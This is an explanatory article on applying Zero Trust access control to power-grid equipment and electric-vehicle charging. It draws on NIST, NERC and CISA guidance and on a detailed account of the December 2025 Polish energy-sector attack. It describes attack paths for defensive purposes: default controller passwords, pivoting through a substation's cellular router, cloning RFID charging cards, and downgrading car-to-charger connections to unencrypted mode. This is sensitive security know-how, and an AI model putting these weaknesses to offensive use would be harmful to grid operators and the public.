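# Zero Trust and machine-learning access control in power grids and charging networks

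## Background: control networks and the idea of Zero Trust

Zero Trust is an approach to computer security in which no user, device or program gains access because of where it sits on a network. To gain access, a requester must pass a check of its identity, the device in use and the circumstances of the request. The idea developed in office computing, and utilities and equipment makers are now trying to apply it to operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as breakers, inverters and car chargers. Some designs also use a machine-learning model in the check, and its mistakes are harder to predict than those of a written rule.

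### Who sends commands to grid equipment

For most of the last century, staff in the utility's own control room issued nearly all the commands on a power grid. They monitored and switched substations through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. Today, much of the newer equipment does not belong to the utility. Distributed energy resources (DERs) are small generators, batteries and controllable loads. They typically sit behind a customer's meter, according to NREL, a US national energy laboratory. EPRI Journal describes the management systems that utilities use to send commands to these devices over public or private networks. The commands often go to smart inverters, which convert the output of solar panels or batteries into grid power and follow instructions on how to do so.

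Other organisations send commands too. An aggregator groups many DERs and runs them together, roughly as if they were one power plant. In the United States, a federal rule called Order No. 2222 lets DERs sell into wholesale markets through an aggregator, according to *Privacy and Security Impacts of DER and DER Aggregators* (2023) by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's bulk grid. Manufacturers send software updates from their own servers. Installers log in to set up or repair equipment, and owners change settings from a phone. A charging station receives commands from its operator's server, often in a common language called the Open Charge Point Protocol (OCPP), and the operator may be passing on a utility's request to reduce load.

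One battery or charger may answer to four or five parties, none of which controls the others' networks. The main US technical standard for connecting DERs, IEEE 1547-2018, does not specify how to verify identities. It covers grid functions and information exchange, but DOEE, Washington, DC's energy and environment department, points out that one clause expressly excludes cybersecurity at the DER interface from the requirements.

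### The perimeter model and the attack in Poland

The older way to protect a control network is to guard its edge. A firewall filters traffic at the boundary, and a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel across the internet, lets staff and contractors connect from outside. NERC's *Zero Trust Security for Electric Operations Technology* (2023) compares this to a bastion. The defences are strong at the boundary but much weaker inside it, so an intruder who takes over one device can use it to attack others.

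Something close to this happened in Poland on 29 December 2025. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later by the Polish incident-response team CERT Polska, describes coordinated, purely destructive attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large heat and power plant. At the farms, the attackers targeted the substation that connects each site to the distribution grid. These substations are unstaffed, and the distribution operator supervises them through a remote terminal unit (RTU), a small computer that reports measurements and relays commands.

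Every affected farm had a single device that served as both firewall and VPN entrance. Its login page was reachable from the internet and required only an account name and password. The attackers wiped the devices afterwards, so CERT Polska could not recover full logs from any of them. Some had had serious software flaws for long periods. CERT Polska also had information that companies in the industry commonly reuse the same accounts and passwords at many sites. If the affected farms did this, one stolen login could have given access to several of them.

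There were few defenses behind the box. The farms had often divided their networks into segments, but the attackers had administrator rights on the same device that kept the segments apart. Most sites used Hitachi RTUs with a factory account named "Default". The attackers logged in with it and loaded corrupted firmware, which made the controllers restart endlessly. A factory password gave them full control of another make of controller, and they deleted its files. Some of the computers that display the substation's status had an administrator password different from the usual one. The attackers failed to break it and did no damage to those computers.

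The distribution operators lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, though the turbines and panels kept generating power. Losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time, according to the analyses CERT Polska cites.

A second investigation took longer and is more relevant to Zero Trust. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* covers a smaller heat and power plant, supplying about 50,000 residents, where a steam turbine stopped that same morning. The plant first attributed the stoppage to an error by contractors who were doing maintenance, but investigators traced it to a wind farm.

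The farm's substation had a cellular router on a private mobile network, which the distribution operator ran for its own control traffic. The operator required the RTU to communicate over a serial link, and the farm complied. But nobody had set a rule for the router's administration page, and the compromised firewall could reach it. From the router, the attackers tunnelled into the private network and began scanning it on 18 December. A misconfiguration allowed any device on that network to contact any other, and the attackers found a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password. After exploring the plant's own network for a week, they put its Siemens controllers into stop mode, which also stopped the turbine.

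The plant's operators recovered quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack that took this route, but its surveys found that the same misconfiguration is common in Poland. It now advises companies to treat such a private network as untrusted and, where they cannot verify its security, to trust it no more than the internet. Investigators disagree about who carried out the attacks. CERT Polska points to a group known as Static Tundra, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence.

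### What Zero Trust requires

The premise that a private network deserves no special trust is more than twenty years old. Gambo and Almulhem (2025), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a review of a decade of research, trace it to the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs who argued in the early 2000s against relying on network borders. The analyst John Kindervag gave the approach its name in 2010. Ten years later Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, wrote what became the standard reference, Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has seven tenets, which its authors describe as an ideal that an organisation may not reach in full. In plain words:

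1. Every data source and computing service is a resource that needs protection. On a grid that takes in a breaker's controller as well as a database.
2. All communication needs securing, wherever it comes from. A request from inside the control centre must meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. The organisation grants access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the fewest privileges that will do the job.
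4. The rules are dynamic. They take account of the requester's identity and the state of the device, and may also weigh past behaviour, the time of day or reports of an attack in progress.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its equipment and trusts none of it by default.
6. Authentication (proving who is asking) and authorisation (establishing what they may do) come before access, and the organisation keeps re-evaluating trust while the access lasts.
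7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its equipment, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve the rules.

The publication is not quite consistent about how often access should be checked. Its definition calls for "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions", but its third tenet grants access per session and allows the evaluation behind it to have happened only "sometime recently". This hardly matters in an office, where a session with the payroll system may last ten minutes. But a control server might keep a connection to a substation open for a month. If access is checked per session, the server passes one check and every later command goes through, including those of an intruder who takes over the server on the third day. With per-request checks, each command to open a breaker is checked separately but has to wait for the result.

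The sixth tenet lets the organisation repeat the check after a set time, when a user asks for a new resource or tries to change one, or when behaviour looks odd. Gambo and Almulhem take the stricter view that verification continues throughout the communication. NERC repeats the per-session tenet and also wants access decisions re-evaluated over time. A buyer therefore has to ask whether a product sold as Zero Trust checks every command or only every login.

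The tenets apply only partly to public charging. Rose and colleagues write them for work within an organisation or with its partners, and exclude anonymous public services, because a company cannot impose its internal policies on strangers' devices. It can set some rules for registered customers. A charging network can therefore demand much more of its own stations and technicians than of an unregistered driver.

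### Where the decision happens

In a Zero Trust system, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point in the path of the request lets it through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues divide the policy decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out.

For example, a technician may want to change the settings of a protection relay, the device that detects a fault and trips a breaker. The technician's laptop sends a request, and the enforcement point holds it and passes on the details. The engine applies the rules to the information it has about the technician, the laptop and the relay. If the engine approves the request, the administrator signals the enforcement point to open a connection to that relay. The administrator can later have the connection closed, for instance after a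 security alert. All these instructions travel on a separate channel from the working traffic.

Rose and colleagues call the area beyond the enforcement point an implicit trust zone. They compare it to an airport's departure area, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is treated as trusted. The checkpoint has no further control over them, so the zone should be as small as possible and the checkpoint as close as possible to what it protects. In Poland, the zone was in effect an entire private mobile network, within which a single default password protected a heat plant's controls.

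The Polish attack is strong evidence against basing trust on network location, but much weaker evidence for any particular replacement. Zero Trust might not have stopped it. Changing the factory passwords and adding a second login factor would have blocked several of the steps without any new architecture. At the wind farms, the attackers also had administrator rights on the firewall, the device most likely to serve as the enforcement point in a new design. Rose and colleagues recognise that a compromised policy administrator could open access that the rules forbid.

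### How a trust algorithm reaches its verdict

The procedure inside the policy engine is the trust algorithm, and Rose and colleagues distinguish such algorithms in two ways. One concerns how the algorithm combines its inputs. A criteria-based algorithm is a checklist, and the requester must satisfy every item. A score-based algorithm turns the inputs into numbers, weights them, and compares the resulting trust score with a threshold set for that resource. Rose and colleagues prescribe no formula, but the simplest is a weighted sum,

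S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is the value of one input, each w is its weight, and the requester gets in if S exceeds the threshold.

The two methods can disagree about the same request. Suppose the technician's laptop lacks recent security patches and everything else is in order. Identity has a weight of 0.4, the device 0.3, past behaviour 0.2 and the time of day 0.1. If the laptop scores 0.2 and the other inputs score 1, the total is 0.4 + 0.06 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.76, so a threshold of 0.7 lets the technician in. A checklist that requires a fully patched laptop does not. A score allows strength in one input to make up for weakness in another, which helps a technician during a storm repair but also helps an intruder with a stolen password. It also allows partial access, so a requester who falls below the threshold may still get permission to read settings but not to change them.

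The algorithms also differ in whether they use the requester's history. A singular algorithm evaluates each request by itself, which is faster, but it can miss an attacker who does only what the stolen account is allowed to do. A contextual algorithm also considers the requester's recent behaviour. In an example from Rose and colleagues, a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day suddenly opens more than 100. A substation router that starts scanning its neighbours, like the one in Poland, would also be acting unusually. Rose and colleagues prefer contextual algorithms where the equipment allows, although the engine must then keep a record of every user's and program's activity.

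Both distinctions show where machine learning can be used. Instead of setting the weights in a score by hand, an engineer can fit them to records of past requests. The result is a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than written rules. A contextual algorithm needs a description of normal behaviour, which an engineer can also derive from data. Machine learning has almost no use in a plain checklist that ignores past requests.

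### Roles, attributes and two kinds of error

Access rules come in two common styles. Role-based access control grants permission according to the requester's role, so a grid operator may open a breaker but an installer may not. Attribute-based access control grants permission according to properties of the requester, the device, the resource and the situation. For example, a rule might let an installer change an inverter's settings only from a registered laptop and during the hours booked for the job. NERC considers role-based control easier to implement and attribute-based control more precise but more complex.

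The two styles are easy to combine. In NERC's example, a grid operator opens the control software on a workstation. The policy engine first checks the workstation's patches, malware scans and security certificate. A workstation that fails can be moved to a quarantine network, where it can reach only the servers that will repair it. The engine then checks whether the operator holds the right role, whether the login is within normal hours and matches earlier use, and whether malware has recently been found in the organisation. Depending on the results, the operator gets full access, reduced access, a demand for a second proof of identity, or a refusal. NERC acknowledges that utilities may find these checks excessive or fear that they create operational risk, and calls those concerns fair.

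The main fear is a false denial, in which the check blocks a legitimate request, as when the control room orders a breaker open to relieve an overloaded line and the system refuses. A false grant is when the check allows an illegitimate request, as when an intruder with a technician's password changes a relay's settings. Papers often call one or the other a "false positive", depending on whether the author counts an alarm or an admission as the positive result. With a score-based check, raising the threshold for access reduces false grants but increases false denials. Rose and colleagues expect a tuning phase after installation, when misconfigured rules turn away people who should get in. They say its length depends on how many errors of either kind the organisation will tolerate.

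### Why a control network differs from an office

An office can tolerate quite a few false denials of access, because an employee who cannot open a file can call the help desk. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) explains why office security practices do not transfer to OT. Office security mainly keeps data confidential and intact, whereas OT security puts human safety first and protection of the physical process second. The guide states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Even a momentary interruption may be unacceptable, and rebooting a device to fix a problem is usually not an option. An office would install a security update overnight, but in OT the vendor and the user must both test it first. The update then waits for the next outage, which operators often have to schedule days or weeks ahead.

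According to NIST, OT components also last 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for office components. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a joint guide by US agencies, describes lifecycles lasting decades. A controller that went into service in 2019, the year before the Zero Trust publication, may well still be running in 2034. Many such devices lack encryption, error logging or even password protection, and have no spare memory or computing power to add them. Some vendors withdraw their support if the owner installs another company's security software without approval.

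Many operators also still use industrial protocols without basic authentication, according to February 2026 guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, quoted by MeriTalk. An intruder on such a network can impersonate a device or alter a message in transit. Secure versions of these protocols have existed for more than twenty years. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* attributes their slow adoption to the gap between what the protocols can do and what operators can realistically deploy and maintain. A command to open a breaker may therefore arrive without proof of who sent it, at a device that could not check such proof. For relays, controllers and sensors with this limitation, NERC looks to the surrounding network, particularly to a gateway, a device that sits in front of the older equipment and performs the checks on its behalf.

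## Checking each request in a grid control network

Suppose an aggregator wants a battery at a factory to discharge at 40 kW during the evening peak. The aggregator's dispatch server sends a command over the internet to a gateway at the site, which passes it to the battery's controller over a local cable. The controller is an older type that cannot check who sent a command, so every check has to happen before the command reaches that cable.

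### From login to battery

A policy engine can recognise only the equipment and accounts that somebody has already listed. *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, the Department of War's list of activities for the US military's own control systems, therefore calls for two inventories, one of user accounts, including shared ones, and one of devices and programs. Staff may compile the device list by hand or with tools that passively monitor network traffic. CISA warns in its joint guide that typical active scanning, in which a tool sends queries across the network, may knock an old device offline.

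The organisation then issues each device a credential, usually a certificate, which is a file that ties a name to a cryptographic key and is signed by an authority the organisation recognises. When the dispatch server connects, it proves that it holds the matching private key. An employee of the aggregator has also logged in, perhaps with a second factor, but only to the aggregator's own system. The gateway at the factory therefore receives the server's certificate but usually nothing that shows which employee or malware caused the order. Lotto, Brighente and Conti (2026) point out in *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* that a device's credential does not establish that the device runs approved firmware or has authority for a particular action. The rest of the check has to establish both.

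The enforcement point then holds the order, as it did the technician's request to the relay, until the policy engine has decided. In Kim and Lawson-Jenkins's (2025) report for the US nuclear regulator, *Implementing Zero Trust for Operational Technology at Nuclear Facilities*, the engine fetches the rule for that battery, a trust score if the design uses one, and current facts about the requester and the situation. It authenticates the server, compares the request with the rule and decides, and the enforcement point lets the order through or drops it.

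The system logs every request and decision, with the identities of the user and the device. Investigators need the log after an incident, and the engine can use it in later decisions.

### The rule itself

Chandrasekaran, Popoola and colleagues (2026), in *ZT-DAC*, built a version of this route for DERs in a laboratory at Iowa State University. A small computer acting as the gateway made the decisions and a firewall enforced them. The rules ran in Open Policy Agent, a program that evaluates rules written as code. It takes requests in JSON, a plain-text format of labelled values. The aggregator's order might look like this:

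```
{
  "requester": "aggregator-17",
  "device": "dispatch-server-2",
  "action": "set_power",
  "battery": "B-0412",
  "kw": 40,
  "valid_until": 1796486460
}
```

The last value is an expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. A rule for such orders, in Open Policy Agent's own language, could read:

```
package grid.battery

default allow := false

now := time.now_ns() / 1000000000

allow if {
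    data.role[input.requester] == "aggregator"
    input.action == "set_power"
    input.battery in data.fleet[input.requester]
    abs(input.kw) <= data.max_kw[input.battery]
    data.healthy[input.device] == true
    now < data.cert_expiry[input.device]
    now < input.valid_until
    not data.threat_flag[input.requester]
    not data.in_maintenance[input.battery]
}
```

The system allows a request only if all nine conditions in the braces hold. Most follow Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who check the combination of role and action, the resource, the device's health and certificate, and any threat flag on the user. The power limit, expiry time and maintenance check are additions.

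In the rule, "input" means what arrived with the request and "data" means what the organisation has on record. The rule takes the server's role and health from the records because an intruder who controls the server could make it report anything. If the health record is missing, the health condition fails and the engine refuses the order. But if the whole list of threat flags is missing, the threat condition passes, because this language treats "not" followed by something absent as true. A broken threat feed would therefore disable one of the nine checks without any visible sign. Engineers can find such gaps by removing each data source in turn and sending a test order.

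Chandrasekaran and colleagues made a table of roles for their rules. A grid operator has full operational control, an aggregator may take only the actions the utility has delegated to it, and owners, installers and manufacturers may take no grid actions. Legitimate requests in their test data include an aggregator's order to its own fleet, sent from a healthy device at a normal hour, while illegitimate requests include a homeowner's attempt to issue voltage settings.

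Such a table is easy to mistranslate into code. Kim and Lawson-Jenkins give the example of a policy that managers cannot write to a certain industrial controller, but the sample rule printed below it denies them read access instead. Under that rule, managers would lose read access that nobody meant to remove, and they could still write to the controller unless the system denied requests by default.

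The rule can also depend on conditions on the grid. *Grid-STIX* (2025), a proposed vocabulary for grid security data, includes maintenance windows, emergency modes, the state of a device's firmware and its login history. One of its examples restricts high-privilege operations during peak demand. That may be wise for a change to relay settings, but it would be counterproductive for the battery order, which is most useful at the peak. Someone who knows how the grid runs needs to review these conditions.

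### What a correct rule can miss

The rule applies to one battery at a time. An intruder who controls the aggregator's server could send the same order to 10,000 batteries. Each order would be within its limit and would pass, but together they would shift 400 MW, about the output of a large gas-fired generating unit. A gateway at one factory cannot count the orders sent to other factories, so a limit on the total has to be enforced where all the orders pass, at the aggregator or the utility.

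A genuine order can also arrive too late. German law requires certain commands to customers' equipment to go through a smart-meter gateway, which relays them over connections encrypted with TLS, which also protects websites. Stoll, Pottkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure*, found that an attacker on the network could delay a command without being able to read or change it. In some configurations the delay could in theory reach about 48 hours, the longest session the specifications permit. In laboratory tests, delayed commands still took effect. The encrypted connection shows who sent a command but not that it is recent. The expiry time in the battery order guards against this if the sender keeps it short and the check happens close to the battery.

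Checks have to continue after the first order goes through. Chandrasekaran and colleagues evaluate every new request within a session and revoke access as soon as the trust score falls below its threshold. Because revocation does not undo the last order, the battery would keep discharging at 40 kW until it received a new order or ran down. An order should therefore also state how long it applies.

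An operator who cuts the connection entirely also loses the battery's measurements. Lotto and colleagues propose withdrawing the right to issue commands while still allowing readings through. But readings from a suspect device may be false, and an intruder could use them to affect the grid if an automatic controller acts on them. Lotto and colleagues would therefore keep the readings on the operator's screen but limit or remove their influence on automatic control.

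### Where the enforcement point can sit

Because the battery's controller cannot enforce the rule itself, some implicit trust zone will remain between it and the enforcement point.

A gateway at the site leaves the smallest unprotected section, in this case a single cable. It can apply a rule as detailed as the one above and then translate the order into the old protocol. The owner has to buy a gateway for each site and keep it patched, and the battery is unreachable when the gateway fails. An attacker on the local cable can still command the battery directly. Help Net Security notes that wrapping old traffic in this way does not protect communications beyond the gateway's coverage. Lotto and colleagues add that a gateway may have no information about the condition of the devices behind it, and that a takeover of the gateway exposes all of them. Ten controllers behind one gateway therefore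 still rely on a shared perimeter, as in the old security model, but on a smaller scale. Lotto and colleagues want the owner to record what the gateway cannot check as a remaining risk, and not to treat the gateway as equal to checks in the device.

A firewall between two parts of a network covers many devices at once, so it costs less per device. A simple firewall filters by address and port. This is often too coarse, because readings, settings, software updates and commands may all share one connection, and the filter passes all of them or none. According to NERC, newer firewalls can inspect individual messages in industrial protocols and allow or block each kind, so they could pass a reading but stop a command. They must decrypt encrypted traffic before inspecting it, and staff must know every legitimate data flow thoroughly to write the rules. An intruder on a device behind the firewall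 can attack neighbouring devices without crossing it. NERC suggests treating each substation as a separate zone or dividing it into several, which reduces the number of neighbours.

Technicians and vendors can instead connect through a jump host, a specially secured computer that is the only entrance for remote users. The technician logs in to it with a second factor and works from there, while the host records the session and can end it when the booked maintenance window closes. CISA strongly recommends jump hosts because they add a login to old networks without changing the equipment. They need frequent patching, and they slow people down. CISA warns that if temporary access does not arrive promptly, staff may set up unofficial routes around the jump host. An intruder who takes over a technician's session can do whatever the technician is allowed to do, and monitoring inside the network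 typically reveals nothing until the malicious commands start. A jump host also does not check orders from the aggregator's server, because the server sends them without a person logging in.

An encrypted tunnel between two sites is often the easiest of these measures to add. It authenticates both ends and protects commands in transit, but it does not check the commands themselves, so an intruder who controls either end can send any command the protocol allows. A tunnel can safely carry requests to an enforcement point, but it is a poor substitute for one. For the battery, a reasonable design would use a tunnel from the aggregator to the factory, a gateway at the factory end to enforce the rule, and a jump host for the people who maintain the gateway.

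### Modbus, DNP3 and IEC 61850

How much of this a site needs depends partly on the protocol its equipment uses. Three protocols are common on power grids, and each has a secure version.

Modbus is the simplest of these protocols. A message contains a device address, a code for an operation such as "write to this register", and a value. Nothing in it identifies the sender. The secure version sends the same message inside a TLS connection in which both sides present certificates. A certificate can contain a role, so a device could let an installer read values but not change them.

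DNP3, a protocol that often connects control centres to substations, does not authenticate the sender in its ordinary form. Version 5 of its extension, DNP3 Secure Authentication, lets the receiving device challenge a critical command, and only a holder of the right key can answer. This proves who sent the command and that nobody altered it, but it does not encrypt the contents.

IEC 61850 is a family of standards for substations, with two different kinds of traffic. MMS messages carry remote-control commands and reports over ordinary internet connections. GOOSE messages carry urgent signals between devices, such as an order to trip a breaker. *IEC-61850 Performance Evaluation in a 5G Cellular Network* (2022) explains that devices place GOOSE data directly in Ethernet frames, bypassing the slower layers that MMS uses. Basic GOOSE has no authentication, so any device on the same network segment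 can fabricate a message, according to *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026). A companion standard, IEC 62351, adds TLS to MMS and gives GOOSE messages a cryptographic code that reveals forgery.

None of these extensions replaces the policy engine, because an order from the aggregator's compromised server would still have a valid certificate or a correct answer to the challenge. They would, however, protect the last stretch of cable, which a gateway cannot.

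CISA reports that equipment supporting the secure versions of these protocols often has them switched off to simplify integration or keep older devices working. Where a vendor's limitations prevent their use, CISA recommends a TLS gateway around the old protocol as the next best option. NERC advises utilities to design new installations so that they can switch to a secure protocol once every connected device supports it. Otherwise, utilities are likely to keep the insecure protocol because changing it is too much trouble.

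### Why authentication comes before encryption

Office security usually treats encryption as a basic requirement, but for OT, CISA's joint guide ranks it below integrity (proof that nobody has altered a message) and authentication. This is largely because a forged message can do more harm than an intercepted one. Someone who can forge commands to a battery controls it, while an eavesdropper gains little from learning that it is discharging at 40 kW.

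Encryption may also delay messages in systems where timing affects safety, and an encrypted connection can fail when a certificate expires. CISA considers digital signatures generally safer because a signed, unencrypted message remains readable after its signing certificate expires.

The guide does not spell out that, to gain this advantage, a device must accept messages after the expiry even though it can no longer fully validate their signatures, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Chandrasekaran and colleagues take the opposite position. In their data, a request from a service provider with the right role and a healthy device is illegitimate if the certificate has expired. Each position is defensible for some commands. A utility might accept a recently expired certificate for readings and refuse it for firmware updates, but it has to decide before the certificate expires.

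CISA wants all traffic into and out of the control network encrypted, especially over telephone companies' lines and other third-party networks. Inside the network, it gives priority to encrypting the parts of a message that reveal what an operator is doing, such as register addresses and operation codes. Rapidly changing measurements are often less sensitive and not worth the computing effort of encrypting them. The battery order crosses the internet, so it needs both signing and encryption as far as the gateway.

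### Separate identity systems for office and plant

All these checks depend on the system that stores accounts and issues credentials, which at many companies is Microsoft's Active Directory. CISA advises against any direct connection between the office and the control network, although sharing one directory would be convenient. An intruder who gets into the office network can steal credentials from the directory and, if the control network accepts the same ones, log in there too. CISA's guide cites Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, as an example of attackers who steal Active Directory credentials. It recommends an entirely separate installation for any control network that uses Active Directory.

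If the office and the plant have separate account systems, employees who work in both need two accounts, and someone has to close both when an employee leaves. If closing the plant account depends on a phone call, a former employee may keep access to the plant. But a separate plant system should keep working when the office network is down or the company has disconnected it during an attack.

The Department of War's list is less consistent on this point. For devices and programs, the department says the control network's identity system should be separate from the office one. For people, it wants local login systems to work with its central credential service and eventually be replaced by it, with documented exceptions for systems that cannot switch. This makes it easier to remove a person's access when they leave, but it brings back some of the dependence that CISA wants to avoid.

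### Once per session, at intervals or for every command

The same list distinguishes three frequencies of authentication. Activity 1.8.1 requires users to authenticate at the start of every session. Activity 1.8.2 requires them to authenticate again at set intervals, several times per session. If a device does not support this, the owner must put other safeguards in place and document them. Both activities belong to the target level, the minimum the department expects of its control systems.

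Activity 1.8.3, called continuous authentication, is an advanced goal without the same deadline. Under it, the organisation monitors the authentication of each transaction for policy violations and escalates any violation to its incident-response process. It does not require commands to wait for approval. An operator could therefore comply by using a system that lets a suspicious command through and alerts a person immediately afterwards, which is too late if the command opens a breaker.

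Authentication is only part of the check, because a user who proves their identity every minute may still send a command that their role does not permit. The list covers permission separately, and at the target level it already calls for attribute-based rules and for enforcement checks on the paths between parts of the network.

The interval between checks makes a large difference for machines. Suppose the battery follows a new order every four seconds to help keep the grid's frequency steady. With hourly checks, an intruder who takes over the session just after a check can send 900 orders before the next one. Withdrawing a certificate may likewise have no effect on an open session until something checks the certificate again. Checking every order against the battery's limit would catch the first one that exceeds it, even if full authentication happens only once an hour.

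### Which messages can wait for a check

Some messages cannot be delayed. IEC 61850-5, a standard from the international electrical standards body IEC (2013), sorts substation messages into types such as protection, operator messages and file transfer. One type covers commands and files with access control, so the standard provides for checks on some traffic. It also defines classes of transfer time, the time a message may take to get from the sending program to the receiving one. *IoT Cloud-based Distribution System State Estimation* (2016) lists the limits. The verdicts in the table are estimates that assume a decision takes 5 milliseconds (ms) on site and 50 ms at a distant control centre.

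| Message | Time limit | Can it carry a per-request check? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection trip or block | 3 ms | No |
| Release or change of status | 10 ms | Not in practice, since a local decision would use half the time |
| Fast automatic exchange between devices | 20 ms | Only with a decision point on site, and with little to spare |
| Slow automatic exchange | 100 ms | Yes, preferably on site |
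| Operator command | 500 ms | Yes, on site or at a control centre |
| Event or alarm | 1,000 ms | Yes, though a check of the connection is usually enough |
| File or log | More than 1,000 ms | Yes |

Sources differ slightly on the strictest time limit. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* gives 4 ms for tripping a line, which leads to the same conclusion.

The design of GOOSE also rules out a question-and-answer exchange. A device sends one message to many receivers without first setting up a connection. *Transient Performance Modelling of 5G Slicing with Mixed Numerologies* (2021) explains that the receivers send no acknowledgement because waiting for one would add delay. The sender repeats the message instead. Each message has a field for how long it remains valid, according to *Evaluation of Time-Critical Communications for IEC 61850-Substation Network Architecture* (2015).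 This field resembles the expiry time in the battery order, but without authentication a forger can fill it in too.

Even adding a cryptographic code to each message can take up much of the time limit. *An Adaptive Overcurrent Protection for Solar-based DC Microgrids Using IEC 61850* (2023) gives the transfer time of a GOOSE message as 0.066 ms on a 100-megabit network and up to 1.8 ms with a security algorithm. The longer time would use 60% of the 3 ms limit, and the system's designers left the security off to gain speed. The delay depends on the algorithm and the hardware, so the 1.8 ms figure does not apply to authentication in general.

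Engineers therefore have to make the access decision for trips in advance. They can specify which devices may send trip signals to which breakers, keep other equipment off that network segment and add authentication codes where the devices are fast enough. Monitoring can run alongside without delaying the signals. CISA suggests watching for a device that transmits too often, which can reveal forged messages even when the protocol is proprietary. NERC calls teleprotection, in which relays at different sites exchange trip signals, an especially difficult case for Zero Trust because it tolerates so little delay.

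The battery order allows much more time, but the location of the decision point still matters. Kim and Lawson-Jenkins compare one central decision point with a separate one in each part of the network. A central decision point makes the rules simpler to maintain, but it is a single point of failure and every request has to travel to it. Local ones answer faster and can keep working during a network outage, but they need a way to share rules and information about attacks.

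A compromise is to decide centrally and let the gateway store the decision. At 17:00 the gateway might receive permission for the aggregator to set the battery anywhere within its power limit until 18:00, and it could then approve each order locally. Lotto and colleagues insist that stored decisions expire and can be explicitly cancelled, because the facts behind them can change. If the aggregator reports a break-in at 17:10 and the gateway has lost its connection to the centre, the gateway will keep approving the intruder's orders for another 50 minutes. A five-minute permission would cut off the intruder within five minutes, but the legitimate aggregator would also lose access whenever the connection failed for longer than that.

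## Identity checks in electric-vehicle charging

The factory battery in the previous section received its orders from a single aggregator, but a public charging session can involve six parties, some of which have had no contact with each other before the driver plugs in.

Suppose a driver stops at a fast charger away from home and pays with a subscription card. A charge point operator runs the station from its server. A mobility operator issued the card and will bill the driver. In Germany one company usually does both jobs, according to *Market-Analysis-Driven Methodology for Assessing Charging Station Cybersecurity* (Löw, Eder and colleagues, 2026). In this example they are separate companies with a roaming agreement, which lets customers of one use the other's stations. While the car charges, the grid operator may ask the charge point operator to reduce its load.

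| Link | Proof of identity | What the parties take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and mobility operator | Card number, app login or a certificate in the car | That the person using the card, app or car is the customer |
| Car and station | The station's certificate, if both use encryption; in the newest standard, both present one | Without encryption, everything |
| Station and operator's server | A password or certificate from the station; usually a certificate from the server | That the operator intended each command |
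| Charge point operator and mobility operator | A secret token or certificate for each company | The card number and the amount of energy reported |
| Charge point operator and grid operator | Usually certificates or a private connection | That the stations will carry out the request |

### Cards and apps

Many public stations identify the customer by a number that they read from a card by radio. In a review of earlier research, *Addressing Weak Authentication like RFID, NFC in Electric Vehicle (EVs)*, Okoye (2025) explains that the card sends the same unencrypted number every time. Anyone who intercepts the number can copy it to another card and charge at the customer's expense. Encrypting the connection between the station and the server does not prevent this, because the station would send the copied number over that connection too.

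A more secure card holds a secret key and uses it to answer a new challenge each time, so a recorded answer can't be reused. To switch to such cards, a network and its roaming partners have to replace their existing cards and possibly their readers.

The OTCEP Forum (2026), a Singapore event on OT security, describes charging apps that check login tokens so poorly that they allow free charging on a large scale, and attackers who take over accounts with stolen passwords. It also warns that some stations supply free power when they cannot reach the server. An attacker can cause this by flooding the connection with OCPP messages. An operator may reasonably prefer letting a few unauthorized drivers charge to leaving drivers stranded, but it should limit how much energy a station supplies in this mode.

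### Plug and Charge

Plug and Charge lets the car identify the customer's contract, so the driver needs no card. It is part of ISO 15118, the family of standards for communication between car and station.

The car and the station set up a TLS connection, in which the station presents a certificate. The car then sends a certificate for the customer's contract with the mobility operator. The station replies with a random number, which the car signs with its private key. The station or its operator checks the signature and follows the chain of certificates back to an authority it recognises. Someone also has to confirm that the contract is still valid. The car never transmits the private key, so an eavesdropper cannot copy it the way they could copy a card number.

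The signature identifies a contract rather than a person, so anyone who drives the car can charge it at the customer's expense. An attacker might also relay the challenge to a victim's car elsewhere and send back the genuine signature. Löw and colleagues cite research in which relay attacks on Plug and Charge led to payment fraud.

Protection depends on the version of the standard. Szakály, Köhler and Martinovic (2024), in *Current Affairs*, describe three versions used with the Combined Charging System (CCS), the main fast-charging system in Europe. The first, DIN SPEC 70121 (2012), has no encryption or other protection for messages. ISO 15118-2 (2014) added TLS and Plug and Charge as options. The newest, ISO 15118-20, requires TLS with certificates from both the car and the station.

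The car and station have to find each other before TLS can start, and this step is vulnerable to attack. The station sends the key to their shared local network in plain text. The signal in the charging cable also leaks as radio waves, so an attacker may be able to capture the key without touching the cable. The car then sends a request to check whether the station supports TLS. Nothing authenticates the reply, so an attacker can reply that the station does not support it, and a car that accepts unencrypted connections will continue without TLS. Szakály and colleagues say the simplest remedy is to stop allowing unencrypted connections.

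### How many stations use TLS

That remedy would currently make many stations unusable. Szakály and colleagues built a device that imitates a car and connected it to 325 fast chargers in the UK, Switzerland, Croatia and Hungary. Only 12% supported TLS, although all but one of the 325 were made after the 2014 standard introduced it. Newer hardware was more capable, and 70% of the chargers made in 2023 supported ISO 15118-2, but a station can support that standard without offering TLS.

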